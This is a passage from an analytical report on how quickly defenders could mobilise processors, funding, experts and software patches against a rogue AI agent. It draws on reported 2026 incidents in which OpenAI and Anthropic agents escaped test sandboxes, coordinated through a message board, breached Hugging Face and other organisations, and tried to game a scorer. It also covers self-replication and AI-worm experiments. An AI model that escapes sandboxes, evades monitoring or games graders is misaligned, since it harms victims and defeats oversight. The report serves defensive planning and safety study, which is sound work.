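Most of what defenders would use against a rogue agent already exists, and they could in principle redirect it at once, whereas a new vaccine has to go through human trials and bombers have to be built in a factory. Data-centre operators switch processors between tasks in minutes, and governments have sent out emergency money within about two weeks. Software repairs have taken much longer, because people have to check each one and then install it on every affected machine.

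### Who has the processors

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry, estimates who uses the world's AI chips in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 processors that would supply the same amount. The table gives its estimates for December 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% interval | Main owner |
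|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

Together these developers used about 6 million H100-equivalents, but Epoch AI thinks that most AI computing power probably goes to other users. Ownership is more concentrated. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. A government seeking access to most of the world's AI chips would therefore have to deal with only five owners, all American.

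Those owners have promised much of the capacity to others. Epoch AI notes that Google's chips serve DeepMind, Google's other products and outside cloud customers. SpaceX rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. When a cloud company runs a developer's model for its own cloud customers, the developer may be unable to move those processors to other work, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

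The easiest processors to redirect are probably those that developers use for research. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its computing power for research and training and the other half to answer users' requests. It could redirect the research and training half, roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents, without interrupting service to its billion or so users, though it would lose time against its competitors.

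### Switching takes minutes, but permission can take longer

The time that large training runs take to restart after an interruption gives a rough measure of the technical delay in redirecting computers. In 2024 Meta reported that a run on 16,384 H100s had stopped 466 times in 54 days and still done useful work more than 90 per cent of the time. Each interruption therefore took less than 17 minutes on average, including the restart. Loading a different program takes longer if engineers first have to write it, connect it to the right data and give it access to the systems it will protect.

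Cloud companies already sell some computing capacity at a discount on terms that let them take it back. Amazon gives these customers two minutes' warning and Google gives them 30 seconds. Large AI developers usually want capacity that nobody can take away, so they sign long contracts for it. These contracts often excuse a supplier when events outside its control prevent delivery, but a cloud company that chose to lend the machines to defenders might not be excused.

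A government order would give the company a better excuse, but it is unclear how far emergency powers reach. America's Defense Production Act covers "materials, services, and facilities", which seems broad enough to include cloud computing, although no president appears to have used it to take processors away from customers. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations to requisition property. Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days, and they lapse after 30 days unless ministers renew them. The European Union's Chips Act lets the Commission make some chip factories fill crisis orders first, but that power does not cover chips already in use in data centres.

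National laws are also of limited use against an attack that crosses borders. A British minister cannot requisition a data centre in Texas, and most of the largest AI data centres are in the United States. Voluntary action may often be faster, because a developer can free its own research processors without a new law, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they paused some training in 2026.

### Two precedents from spring 2020

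The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium took about a week to set up. IBM, the White House science office, the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation organized it, and the White House announced it on 22 March 2020. Its members included national laboratories, universities, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Researchers applied in one place, a panel judged their proposals, and members offered suitable machines to the projects it approved.

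The consortium started with 16 computing systems with a combined speed of about 330 petaflops, or 330 million billion calculations a second. By November it had 43 members and about 600 petaflops, and had received more than 175 proposals from researchers. Many of the machines belonged to public laboratories and universities that already divided computer time among scientists. Lending those machines mostly meant moving other research back in the queue, which is easier than cutting off a paying customer.

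Folding@home, a project then led from Washington University in St. Louis, reached a larger capacity by asking the public for help. It simulates how proteins move by dividing the work among volunteers' home computers. It had about 30,000 active machines when it announced on 27 February that it would study the new coronavirus. On 25 March it passed an exaflop, or 1,000 petaflops, and by mid-April it reported 2.4 exaflops. So many volunteers joined that its servers couldn't hand out work fast enough, and many computers sat idle until the researchers added servers and prepared more simulations.

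Both efforts produced useful science. Folding@home's researchers found more than 50 "cryptic pockets" in the virus's proteins, which are places where a drug might attach that are hidden when the protein is in its usual shape. Volunteers' computers also helped rank candidate molecules for the COVID Moonshot, an open project to design an antiviral drug. In one consortium project, a team at Duke University simulated the flow of air when two patients share a ventilator. But neither effort gave doctors a new medicine in 2020, because a promising molecule still had to go through laboratory work and human trials.

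Folding@home's peak was small by current standards. An H100 chip can perform about 67 trillion calculations a second at the ordinary precision such simulations use, so roughly 36,000 of them would match it. That is 2 per cent of the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Home computers are also poor at jobs in which the machines must constantly exchange data, such as training a large model. But defenders could use them for a search that splits into separate pieces, such as testing thousands of programs for the same flaw.

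### Money

Public money is spent in three steps. A legislature appropriates it, which only gives permission to spend. An agency then commits it through a contract or grant, and the recipient gets paid and buys something. Reports of an emergency response often give the amount appropriated, although defenders can use the money only after the last step.

Governments can approve and distribute money quickly once politicians agree that there is an emergency. On 24 February 2020 the White House asked Congress for money to fight COVID-19, and President Trump signed an $8.3 billion package 11 days later. A much larger relief act followed on 27 March. The first payments to households reached bank accounts about two weeks later, because the tax authority already had many people's account details. A small-business loan programme opened on 3 April and had committed its entire $349 billion by 16 April,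 through banks that already knew many of the borrowers.

Spending was far slower when agencies had to choose among complicated projects. In August 2022 Congress provided $39 billion to support chip factories in the United States. The Commerce Department had to write rules, invite applications and negotiate terms with each company, and it completed its first award 25 months later, in September 2024. Some of that care was sensible, since a badly chosen factory would have wasted billions.

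Money for fighting a rogue agent would probably move faster if it paid for more of something agencies already bought, such as cloud computing from an existing supplier or overtime for a security firm. A company can spend its own cash even sooner. But money can't quickly create new processors or experts, so at first it would mostly take existing ones away from other buyers.

### Expertise

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in an August 2026 post that it had moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. Management can order such a move because the engineers already work for the company and know something about its systems. Moving experts between organizations is harder, and moving them within one can also be hard, as the CDC's test laboratory found in January 2020.

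New arrivals also need help before they are much use. Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of an IBM operating system in the 1960s, observed that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Experienced engineers have to stop their own work to teach the new ones, and everyone has more colleagues to coordinate with. Even an excellent programmer from a product team may need weeks to learn how attackers think or how an unfamiliar security system works.

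A flaw in Log4j shows how much skilled labour a simple repair can take. Log4j is a small, free component that records what a program does, and programmers had built it into an enormous number of products. The flaw became public on 9 December 2021, and Log4j's maintainers released a repair at about the same time. The American cybersecurity agency gave federal departments until 23 December to deal with affected systems that took in data from the internet.

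One department spent 33,000 hours responding to the Log4j flaw, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated it. That is about 16 years of full-time work for one person. Much of the difficulty was finding every copy of Log4j, since few organizations had a list of the components in their software. The board also found that the work had delayed other important tasks, including the response to other flaws. It expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

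### Repairing the flaws that AI finds

Since April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing has been an unplanned test of what happens when AI finds software flaws faster but people still have to approve and install the repairs. Anthropic gave about 50 partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was withholding from the public until it had stronger safeguards against misuse. Anthropic says each partner was using the model on a large scale within weeks. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May.

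Anthropic also used its models to examine open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026), shows that by 2 November Claude models, including Mythos Preview, had found 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, more than half of them without an outside review, and maintainers had patched 629 of these, about 12 per cent.

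According to the dashboard, human review limits how many flaws Anthropic can report. In October the company said it had checked only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws and was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). As early as May, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed more time to design patches.

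In May, Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. The typical flaw probably takes longer, because the average can include only finished repairs, and maintainers had by then patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported. Many of the other reports were recent, but some maintainers have taken far longer than two weeks. In November, Anthropic still held serious reports that were more than 90 days old and past its deadline for publication.

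Outside observers are less impressed by the project. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). That was 15 more than in early September, although Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings in the same period. The ledger probably misses many repairs, since Garrity had traced 442 entries in the standard public catalogue of flaws to Anthropic. But he also found that many reports were duplicates, and that maintainers had to spend time on some that were wrong. The maintainer of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports and rejected 19.

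Maintainers may also have had good reasons to put other work first. Garrity knew of attackers using only two of the 442 flaws. In an emergency, maintainers would know which flaws a rogue agent was exploiting and would presumably drop other work to repair them. Anthropic's policy is to give maintainers only seven days before publishing a flaw that attackers are already exploiting. The dashboard therefore measures how fast maintainers work under a heavy load in ordinary times, and they could probably repair a few urgent flaws much faster.

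Repairs were faster when the software's owner made them, because nobody had to report the flaw to an outsider, wait for an answer and argue about whether it was real. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using Claude Security, a tool for checking their own code, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks.

A patch protects only the machines that install it. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that organizations took about 55 days from a patch's release to fix half of the flaws on the American government's list of those attackers were known to be using. Adding Anthropic's two weeks from report to patch gives about 69 days between the report of a flaw and partial protection. An agent with ten doublings left would complete them in that time if each took less than about 7 days.

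Anthropic has responded by giving maintainers less time. From January 2027 it will wait 30 days instead of 90 before publishing the high- and critical-severity flaws it reports, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). It reasons that another AI model is increasingly likely to find the same flaw, so secrecy protects users for a shorter time. It will agree on longer schedules for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure. A shorter deadline may persuade some maintainers to hurry, but it doesn't increase the hours they can work, and if they miss it, attackers will learn about the flaw sooner.

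### Would AI allow a late change of course?

Drexler expects AI to remove many of these delays. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he defines implementation capacity as the ability to design, produce, deploy and later change complex systems. He argues that AI will speed up each of these stages and that people will often be able to overcome obstacles that look fixed. For example, they could replace an entire slow process or bypass an organization that refuses to change. AI could also write programs with mathematical proofs that they work correctly, leaving human reviewers much less to check.

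Drexler concludes that AI will allow the "rapid, coordinated deployment" of defensive systems on a scale that would make attack pointless. Governments could then turn to defence late, after years of competing with each other. He is writing mainly about rivalry between states, but the claim would also apply to a rogue agent. If defenders could design and install protection across the world within days, most latent resources would be available almost as soon as somebody decided to use them.

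Drexler expects this late change to require preparation. He wants analysts to study verification methods and work out plans while their leaders are still committed to other policies. Having a plan ready when the leaders change their minds would shorten the decision and redirection stages, but it would not by itself give anyone permission to install new software on other people's machines.

A recent programming project supports part of his argument. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Bun has more than 22 million downloads a month and consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it to Rust, which prevents many common memory errors, and estimated that a small team would need a full year. Sumner works for Anthropic,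 which bought Bun in December 2025, so he is describing his employer's product.

Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tried them on 3 of the 1,448 files. Then he ran up to 64 copies of Claude at a time. One copy translated a file, two others looked for mistakes, and another corrected them. The copies had to fix about 16,000 compiler errors in the first complete version before they could start on the failing tests. They also overwrote each other's work until Sumner changed their instructions. On 14 May 2026 the new version passed every test on all six types of system that Bun supports, and he merged it into the main code.

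Sumner had two advantages that defenders might lack. Bun already had a test suite with about a million checks that didn't depend on the program's language, so Claude could check at once whether a change had broken something. A team designing protection against an unfamiliar attack would first have to decide what to test. Sumner could also approve the change himself, without asking thousands of other owners.

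Even in Bun's case, the code still had to be released after it was merged, and Sumner wrote that he was not yet confident enough to do that. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, began using the Rust version on 17 June, 44 days after the translation began. Willison (2026), a programmer who examined his own copy of Claude Code, noted on 19 July that Bun's latest ordinary release was still the one from 12 May, although users could install a test version. Compared with Sumner's estimate of a year, AI made the writing and testing about 33 times faster, but it shortened the time to first wide use by a factor of only about eight.

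*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of many more programmers, found a similar drop-off between writing code and releasing it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers made 180 per cent more commits (recorded changes to code) and worked on 50 per cent more projects, but published only 30 per cent more releases.

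Demirer and his co-authors attribute the gap to work that people still have to do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort at the next stage, so more of one is a poor replacement for the other. For example, if the two inputs start out equally important and human effort stays the same, doubling the supply of code raises the next stage's output by about 21 per cent. Even an unlimited supply raises it by only 26 per cent.

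The study also found more new apps on four app marketplaces, but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. MIT Sloan likewise reports no matching rise in downloads or user reviews. Low demand for another app is a poor guide to demand for a security patch during an attack, so the release figure matters more for defence. That figure comes from public projects and may not apply to companies' private software. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) also finds a broad rise in public coding activity, but warns that this does not establish how much more usable software people have produced.

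Drexler could reply that most of these developers added AI to an old process, while Sumner built a new one in which AI also did the reviewing. Demirer and his co-authors acknowledge that their estimate could change if AI tools took over more of the later stages. People might also accept less review in an emergency, as the FDA did with COVID-19 tests. On this evidence, the early stages of a software response could shrink from months to days, but nobody has yet shown that checking and installing the software across many organizations could speed up as much.

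Updates can be installed very quickly where owners have agreed to it beforehand, but a faulty one can then do widespread damage before it is withdrawn. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty automatic update to its customers and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, many of which had to be repaired by hand. A good update could have reached the same machines just as quickly. A hurried defence against a rogue agent would need that kind of access and enough testing to avoid disabling hospitals and airlines.

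### Observed redirection times

The times in the table start from different events, so they are useful mainly for comparing orders of magnitude.

| Resource | Observed redirection time | Slowest step |
|---|---|---|
| Processors that one company controls | Less than 17 minutes on average to restart a large training run | Deciding whose work to interrupt |
| Supercomputers for COVID-19 research | About a week to form the consortium | Turning predictions into treatments |
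| Volunteers' home computers | About four weeks to pass an exaflop | Preparing and handing out the work |
| Money through existing channels | About two weeks from law to first household payments | Agreeing on the law |
| Money for new chip factories | 25 months from law to first completed award | Choosing projects and negotiating terms |
| Security staff, for the Log4j flaw | Two weeks to the first federal deadline, years to remove every copy | Finding the affected systems |
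| Repairs to open-source software | Two weeks on average for finished patches, with 12 per cent of reported flaws patched by November 2026 | Human review and maintainers' time |
| Installation of patches for flaws under attack | About 55 days to deal with half | Owners' testing and updating |
| Translation of Bun by AI | 11 days to merge, 44 days to first wide use | Gaining enough confidence to release it |

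## How quickly have rogue AI actions been noticed and answered?

A data-centre operator can move processors to a new task in minutes, but only after somebody has noticed an attack, found out what is behind it and decided what to do. Incidents in 2026 give some idea of how long these early stages of the mobilization lag take. AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into systems that their developers had never meant them to reach, and both companies later published timelines, parts of OpenAI's precise to the minute. The agents fit the definition of a rogue agent only loosely, since they were trying to pass tests rather than gain power, but people still had to notice and stop them.

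### The warnings before the attack

In spring 2026 OpenAI was training new research models in sandboxes, which are virtual computers meant to keep an agent away from the internet and from other agents. Some tasks were impossible because the agent couldn't reach a file it needed. The agents could use an internal server that supplied software packages, and on 12 May one of them left a note there to ask whether any other agent had a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and by 26 May agents had also used the server to reach the internet.

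An internal team at OpenAI noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access almost at once, according to the company's technical report of August 2026. But nearly six weeks later, the leaders responsible for security incidents still did not know about the message board or understand what it meant.

On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can exploit software flaws, gained administrator access to the package server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the test and found that the agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. The agents carried on for another week, until their activity crashed the server late on 4 July. Responders only then discovered how much control the agents had, and took the server offline on 5 July.

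OpenAI rebuilt the server, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again by 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Most of the delay was at the decision stage, since the first alert came within about a day of the takeover. The staff's choice is easier to understand because ExploitGym asks agents to hack things, so an alert about hacking could easily look like the test working as intended.

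### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, and the agents worked out that it might also hold material about their test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of why the agents attacked it. Two staff from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They counted roughly 1,200 agents that sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack.

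Many of the agents had tasks that no model had ever answered correctly. According to OpenAI, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks were of this kind, and they made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents soon found a way to produce the right answers without doing the work. But they believed that the automatic scorer would check how they had got each answer, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

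On 10 July an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. At 04:38 UTC on 11 July, a Saturday, agents extracted secret data from one of Hugging Face's working servers, and by 16:07 they were running their own commands there. In less than 13 hours they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator access to several groups of machines. They copied private source code and some private data.

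It is unclear how soon Hugging Face noticed the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says an AI-based monitoring system connected the separate signals and flagged the attack. But the system rated its finding too low to wake the response team in time, according to Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Hack was Cheap Persistence at Work*. Recorded Future sells security monitoring and has an interest in stressing this failure, but Hugging Face itself has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. Anzenna, another security company, points out that Hugging Face has not said when the alert fired, so nobody outside Hugging Face can tell how long the mistake delayed the response.

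Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to a summary of its technical timeline by the blogger Dubach. That was two to three days after the first breach. Daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* show that the attack was already fading, with 7,677 actions on 11 July, 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July. METR found that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons it could not determine. Hugging Face therefore faced a weaker attacker by the last day, which it could not count on with an agent whose runs had no end.

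Hugging Face then used AI to find out what the agents had done. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run on their own computers, and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days.

### How OpenAI found out that its agents were responsible

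When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it knew that the attacker was an autonomous system of AI agents but not which model powered the system or who was running it. The company reported the attack to the police. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

Meanwhile, agents were still breaking into OpenAI's research systems, which they had been attacking since 9 July. An alert about this went off at 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. The agents made their largest gains of the day between those two times. They read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. They also took full control of a machine and created a new administrator account.

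On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. The company had already replaced two of them during its own response to the attack. Its investigation had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and an account the agents had used to store files on another company's service. OpenAI then concluded that its agents were probably responsible.

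Willison (2026) reconstructed this sequence in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, using a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference on 5 August. OpenAI learned of its role only when it asked for the credentials to be cancelled. The company had been in contact with Hugging Face three days earlier, but had no reason then to compare their records. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

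Hugging Face did not need to know who was attacking to shut the agents out. Nobody stopped the agents themselves for another six days after that, and they used the time to break further into OpenAI's systems. They could also have tried other companies. A victim can usually block an attacker without identifying it, but somebody has to find the machines the attacker runs on to switch it off.

Even OpenAI, which owned those machines, needed more than a week to finish. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 message-board locations. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of models behind most of the attack. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. It then found one more version still running with little traffic and shut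 it down on 29 July. An agent with copies on other people's computers would presumably be much harder to remove.

### Pausing and restarting training

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company also delayed its most advanced runs of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. On 18 August it announced that it had paused such training for two weeks for models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, 39 days after OpenAI linked its agents to the attack.

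OpenAI had already stopped the agents when those 39 days began, so the length of the pause doesn't measure how long it took to contain them. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its security and monitoring, partly because of the abilities of Astra, a model it was preparing to release. The pause shows that a company can stop some of its most valuable work for weeks without a government order.

Outside investigators started later than OpenAI's own responders. The METR and Redwood team first worked at OpenAI's offices on 29 July and spent six days there over three visits. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report, but METR says the report notes any redactions important to its conclusions. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full independent investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

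A second pause, in September, was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around the limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. According to a Press Trust of India report that month, OpenAI stopped the run and then decided to pause all other activity in which its most capable models used tools, whether in training, testing or deployment. It had announced this by 25 September. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents probed American government websites. If that account is right, months may have passed between the first incident and the pause, but OpenAI could have stopped the individual agents much earlier.

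OpenAI reacted much more strongly in September than in June. In June, staff knew that agents were using a message board and probing the network, but they let the test continue. In September, one agent's contact with a chatbot apparently helped lead the company to stop most work on its best models. OpenAI had better monitoring by then, and the attack on Hugging Face had probably also made it more willing to act. Knorr thought that peaceful nations often fail to act until severely provoked, and the same seems to have been true of OpenAI.

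### The breaches during Anthropic's tests

Anthropic discovered its own incidents because OpenAI had disclosed one. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching the records of its past cybersecurity tests. That day it found signs that some models might have reached the internet, and it suspended all such tests. By 24 July it had identified three breaches. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* dates the earliest breach to April. Anthropic told the affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July.

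According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude models reached the internet while using test environments run by an outside company, then broke into the real systems of three organisations, believing they were still inside a simulation. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found that six were involved, or about one in 23,500.

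So Anthropic needed at most two days to find breaches that had gone unnoticed for up to 16 weeks. The evidence was already in its records, but nobody had looked for it. Two of the three victims had not noticed anything either, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026). Anthropic later paused some of its AI training and strengthened its security, according to OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

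### The intervals

In the table, attribution means linking an incident to a particular developer's agents, and containment means the first step that cut off the agents' access or stopped them. "Unknown" means the interval can't be calculated from published dates.

| Incident | Act to detection | Detection to attribution | Attribution to containment | Containment to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
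| OpenAI's package server, June | About a day | Unknown, apparently short | About 8 days, and agents were back online 3 days later | A month at most |
| Hugging Face's systems, July | Unknown, less than 3 days | 7 to 9 days | Hugging Face cut off access 7 days before attribution | 3 days |
| OpenAI's research systems, July | 10 days | Less than 6 hours | Began within hours, but the last version ran for 10 more days | 1 to 2 days |
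| Earliest breach in Anthropic's tests, April | 12 to 16 weeks | None, because Anthropic was searching its own records | Tests stopped the same day, but the end of the breach itself is unknown | 7 days |
| OpenAI training run, September | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 5 days at most |

When a company discloses an incident is a poor guide to how fast it responded. The public learned of Anthropic's April breach more than three months after it happened, but the test run that caused it may have ended within hours. The delay still matters for defence, because other companies couldn't check their records for a breach they had not heard of.

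In the race model, the delay D starts at detection. On 19 July, OpenAI responded five and a half hours after the alert. An agent with ten doublings left would have had to double every 33 minutes to finish first, which is close to the fastest copying time in the laboratory experiments by Air and colleagues. In June, containment came about 8 days after the alert, so the same agent would have finished first by doubling every 19 hours. OpenAI had much the same staff and tools both times, so most of the difference came from how seriously people took the alert.

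The number of agents involved also grew quickly. More than 50 had found the main message board within a few hours of its creation on 8 July, and about 700 were attacking Hugging Face by the afternoon of 11 July, a doubling about every 17 hours. But OpenAI had launched all of these agents and was paying for their processors. The group grew by recruiting agents that were already running, so it could never have exceeded the number OpenAI had launched. An independent agent would have to find its own computing power, which would probably slow it down.

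These few incidents are not a fair sample of what rogue agents might do. A breach that nobody finds has no detection time, so the published times are probably shorter than the true average. The agents also made little effort to hide from people. About 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined contained successfully disguised actions, but those agents were trying to deceive an automatic scorer. None of the agents was attempting a takeover. A Hugging Face employee who helped to write its technical account told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". An agent planning a takeover would have good reason to avoid detection and to prepare for the defenders' response.

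Other features of the incidents also slowed the response, so the next one might be faster. OpenAI had switched off many safeguards to measure what its models could do. In preliminary experiments after the attack, an AI reviewer that OpenAI offers customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. This result comes from OpenAI itself, as do nearly all the dates for its response, because METR did not examine that response. People who have been through one such incident should also recognize the next one sooner, at least for a while.

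The responders in these cases also relied mostly on resources they already controlled. OpenAI could stop its own tests on its own machines, and Hugging Face could change its own passwords. Both brought in outside experts, but neither had to ask a competitor for processors or a government for permission to shut down somebody else's data centre. The times in the table therefore cover the early stages of the lag and are weak evidence of how long it would take to redirect resources across a whole economy.

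### When governments don't know whom to blame

If an agent attacked hospitals or power stations, governments would have to make many of the decisions, possibly before they knew what was responsible. RAND examined this problem in its Robot Insurgency exercise, which it described in October 2025. Participants played the senior officials who advise an American president on national security. In four two-hour sessions, the players favoured incompatible responses depending on whom they blamed.

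A government that suspects a foreign state may threaten to retaliate and stop sharing information with it. If a rogue agent is actually responsible, the government may need that state's help to find and shut down the agent's copies, and threats made in the first days could make such help impossible. Waiting for better evidence avoids this mistake but gives the agent more time.

RAND also found the American government poorly prepared for such a decision, both in its ability to analyse an AI-driven attack quickly and in its existing plans. A two-hour game can't show how long the real decision would take. Real officials would have intelligence agencies and more time, but they would also face the consequences of a wrong accusation.

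The Hugging Face attack was a mild version of the same problem. For five days after the company's disclosure, the public knew that an autonomous system had broken into an important AI platform but not who was running it. The agents were running in an American company's test, but a foreign intelligence service or a criminal gang would have been a reasonable guess. If the target had been a power grid, officials might have spent those days preparing to act against the wrong country.

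## Could a rogue AI agent do irreversible harm before the response takes effect?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face used OpenAI's processors, but a rogue agent trying to act faster than the world could respond would have to run on other people's machines, keep control of them and continually add more. In laboratory tests, AI models have copied themselves onto poorly protected servers in less than an hour. There is much less evidence that an agent could acquire chips, money or factories nearly that fast, and how much of each it would need depends on the harm it is trying to do.

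### How well AI models copy themselves

In the experiments by Air and colleagues, each target server had one easily exploited flaw and no further defences. An AI model had to break in and install a copy of a model there, along with the software that lets it act as an agent. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered requests. The researchers left out runs in which the model refused the task, which for some models was more than half.

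Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 runs (81 per cent). Claude Opus 4, released by Anthropic nine months earlier, succeeded in 2 of 36. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33 per cent of its runs and the older GPT-5 in none. These models had no access to their own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so they installed copies of Qwen, a freely available family of models. The Qwen models did copy themselves, with success rates from zero to 33 per cent depending on the version.

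In a separate demonstration, a small Qwen model spread from one server to three more, on three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. Only the newest copy attacked the next server, so the number of copies grew by one each time. For the population to double, the older copies would have to keep attacking too, and failed attempts would slow the growth. If every copy made one attempt an hour and never ran out of targets, the population would double about every 70 minutes at Opus 4.6's success rate. At 6 per cent, the rate at which a larger Qwen model completed the third step of a chain, doubling would take about 12 hours.

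Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, measured how fast a worm spreads through a network when it uses an AI model to work out a new attack for each machine. They released it into a sealed network of 33 virtual machines in 15 tests of seven days each. On average, it reached half of the network in about five days and had copied itself to 20 machines by the end. Reaching half of the network took roughly four doublings, or one every 30 hours, although the number of infected machines at first rose linearly and then levelled off.

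The network was easy to infect because every machine had a planted flaw, could reach every other machine, and ran no security software. Only five of the 33 machines represented computers with AI chips. The rest had to send their questions to a model running elsewhere, so infecting them extended the worm's reach but gave it no more computing power. The race model measures an agent by its processors, so in those terms the worm grew much less than the count of infected machines suggests. Guan and colleagues expect such worms to speed up as models and hardware improve.

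Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, divides self-replication into tasks such as obtaining computing power. It runs these in a sandbox, with simulated cloud companies and payment processors where possible. A model probably needs to be able to do every task to replicate, but even then it might fail to combine them. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, success rates rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years. But AISI thought models "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", partly because they struggled to gain and keep access to new computers. It also had no evidence that models had tried to replicate without prompting. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that the improvement appears only in controlled, simplified settings.

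The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, reached much the same conclusion. It defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It concluded that current systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at the level this would require. For example, they could not reliably pass the identity checks that cloud companies use, and they lost track of long tasks. Some of this is now out of date. The report says that the length of task agents can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, whereas Air and colleagues, writing in May, give a doubling time of about four months.

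*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". The label describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. The paper rated autonomous replication lower, as "speculative", because it had only two studies on this and they disagreed. One reported that models copied themselves, but it gave them direct access to the target machine. The other, AISI's test of component tasks, found that models still fell short.

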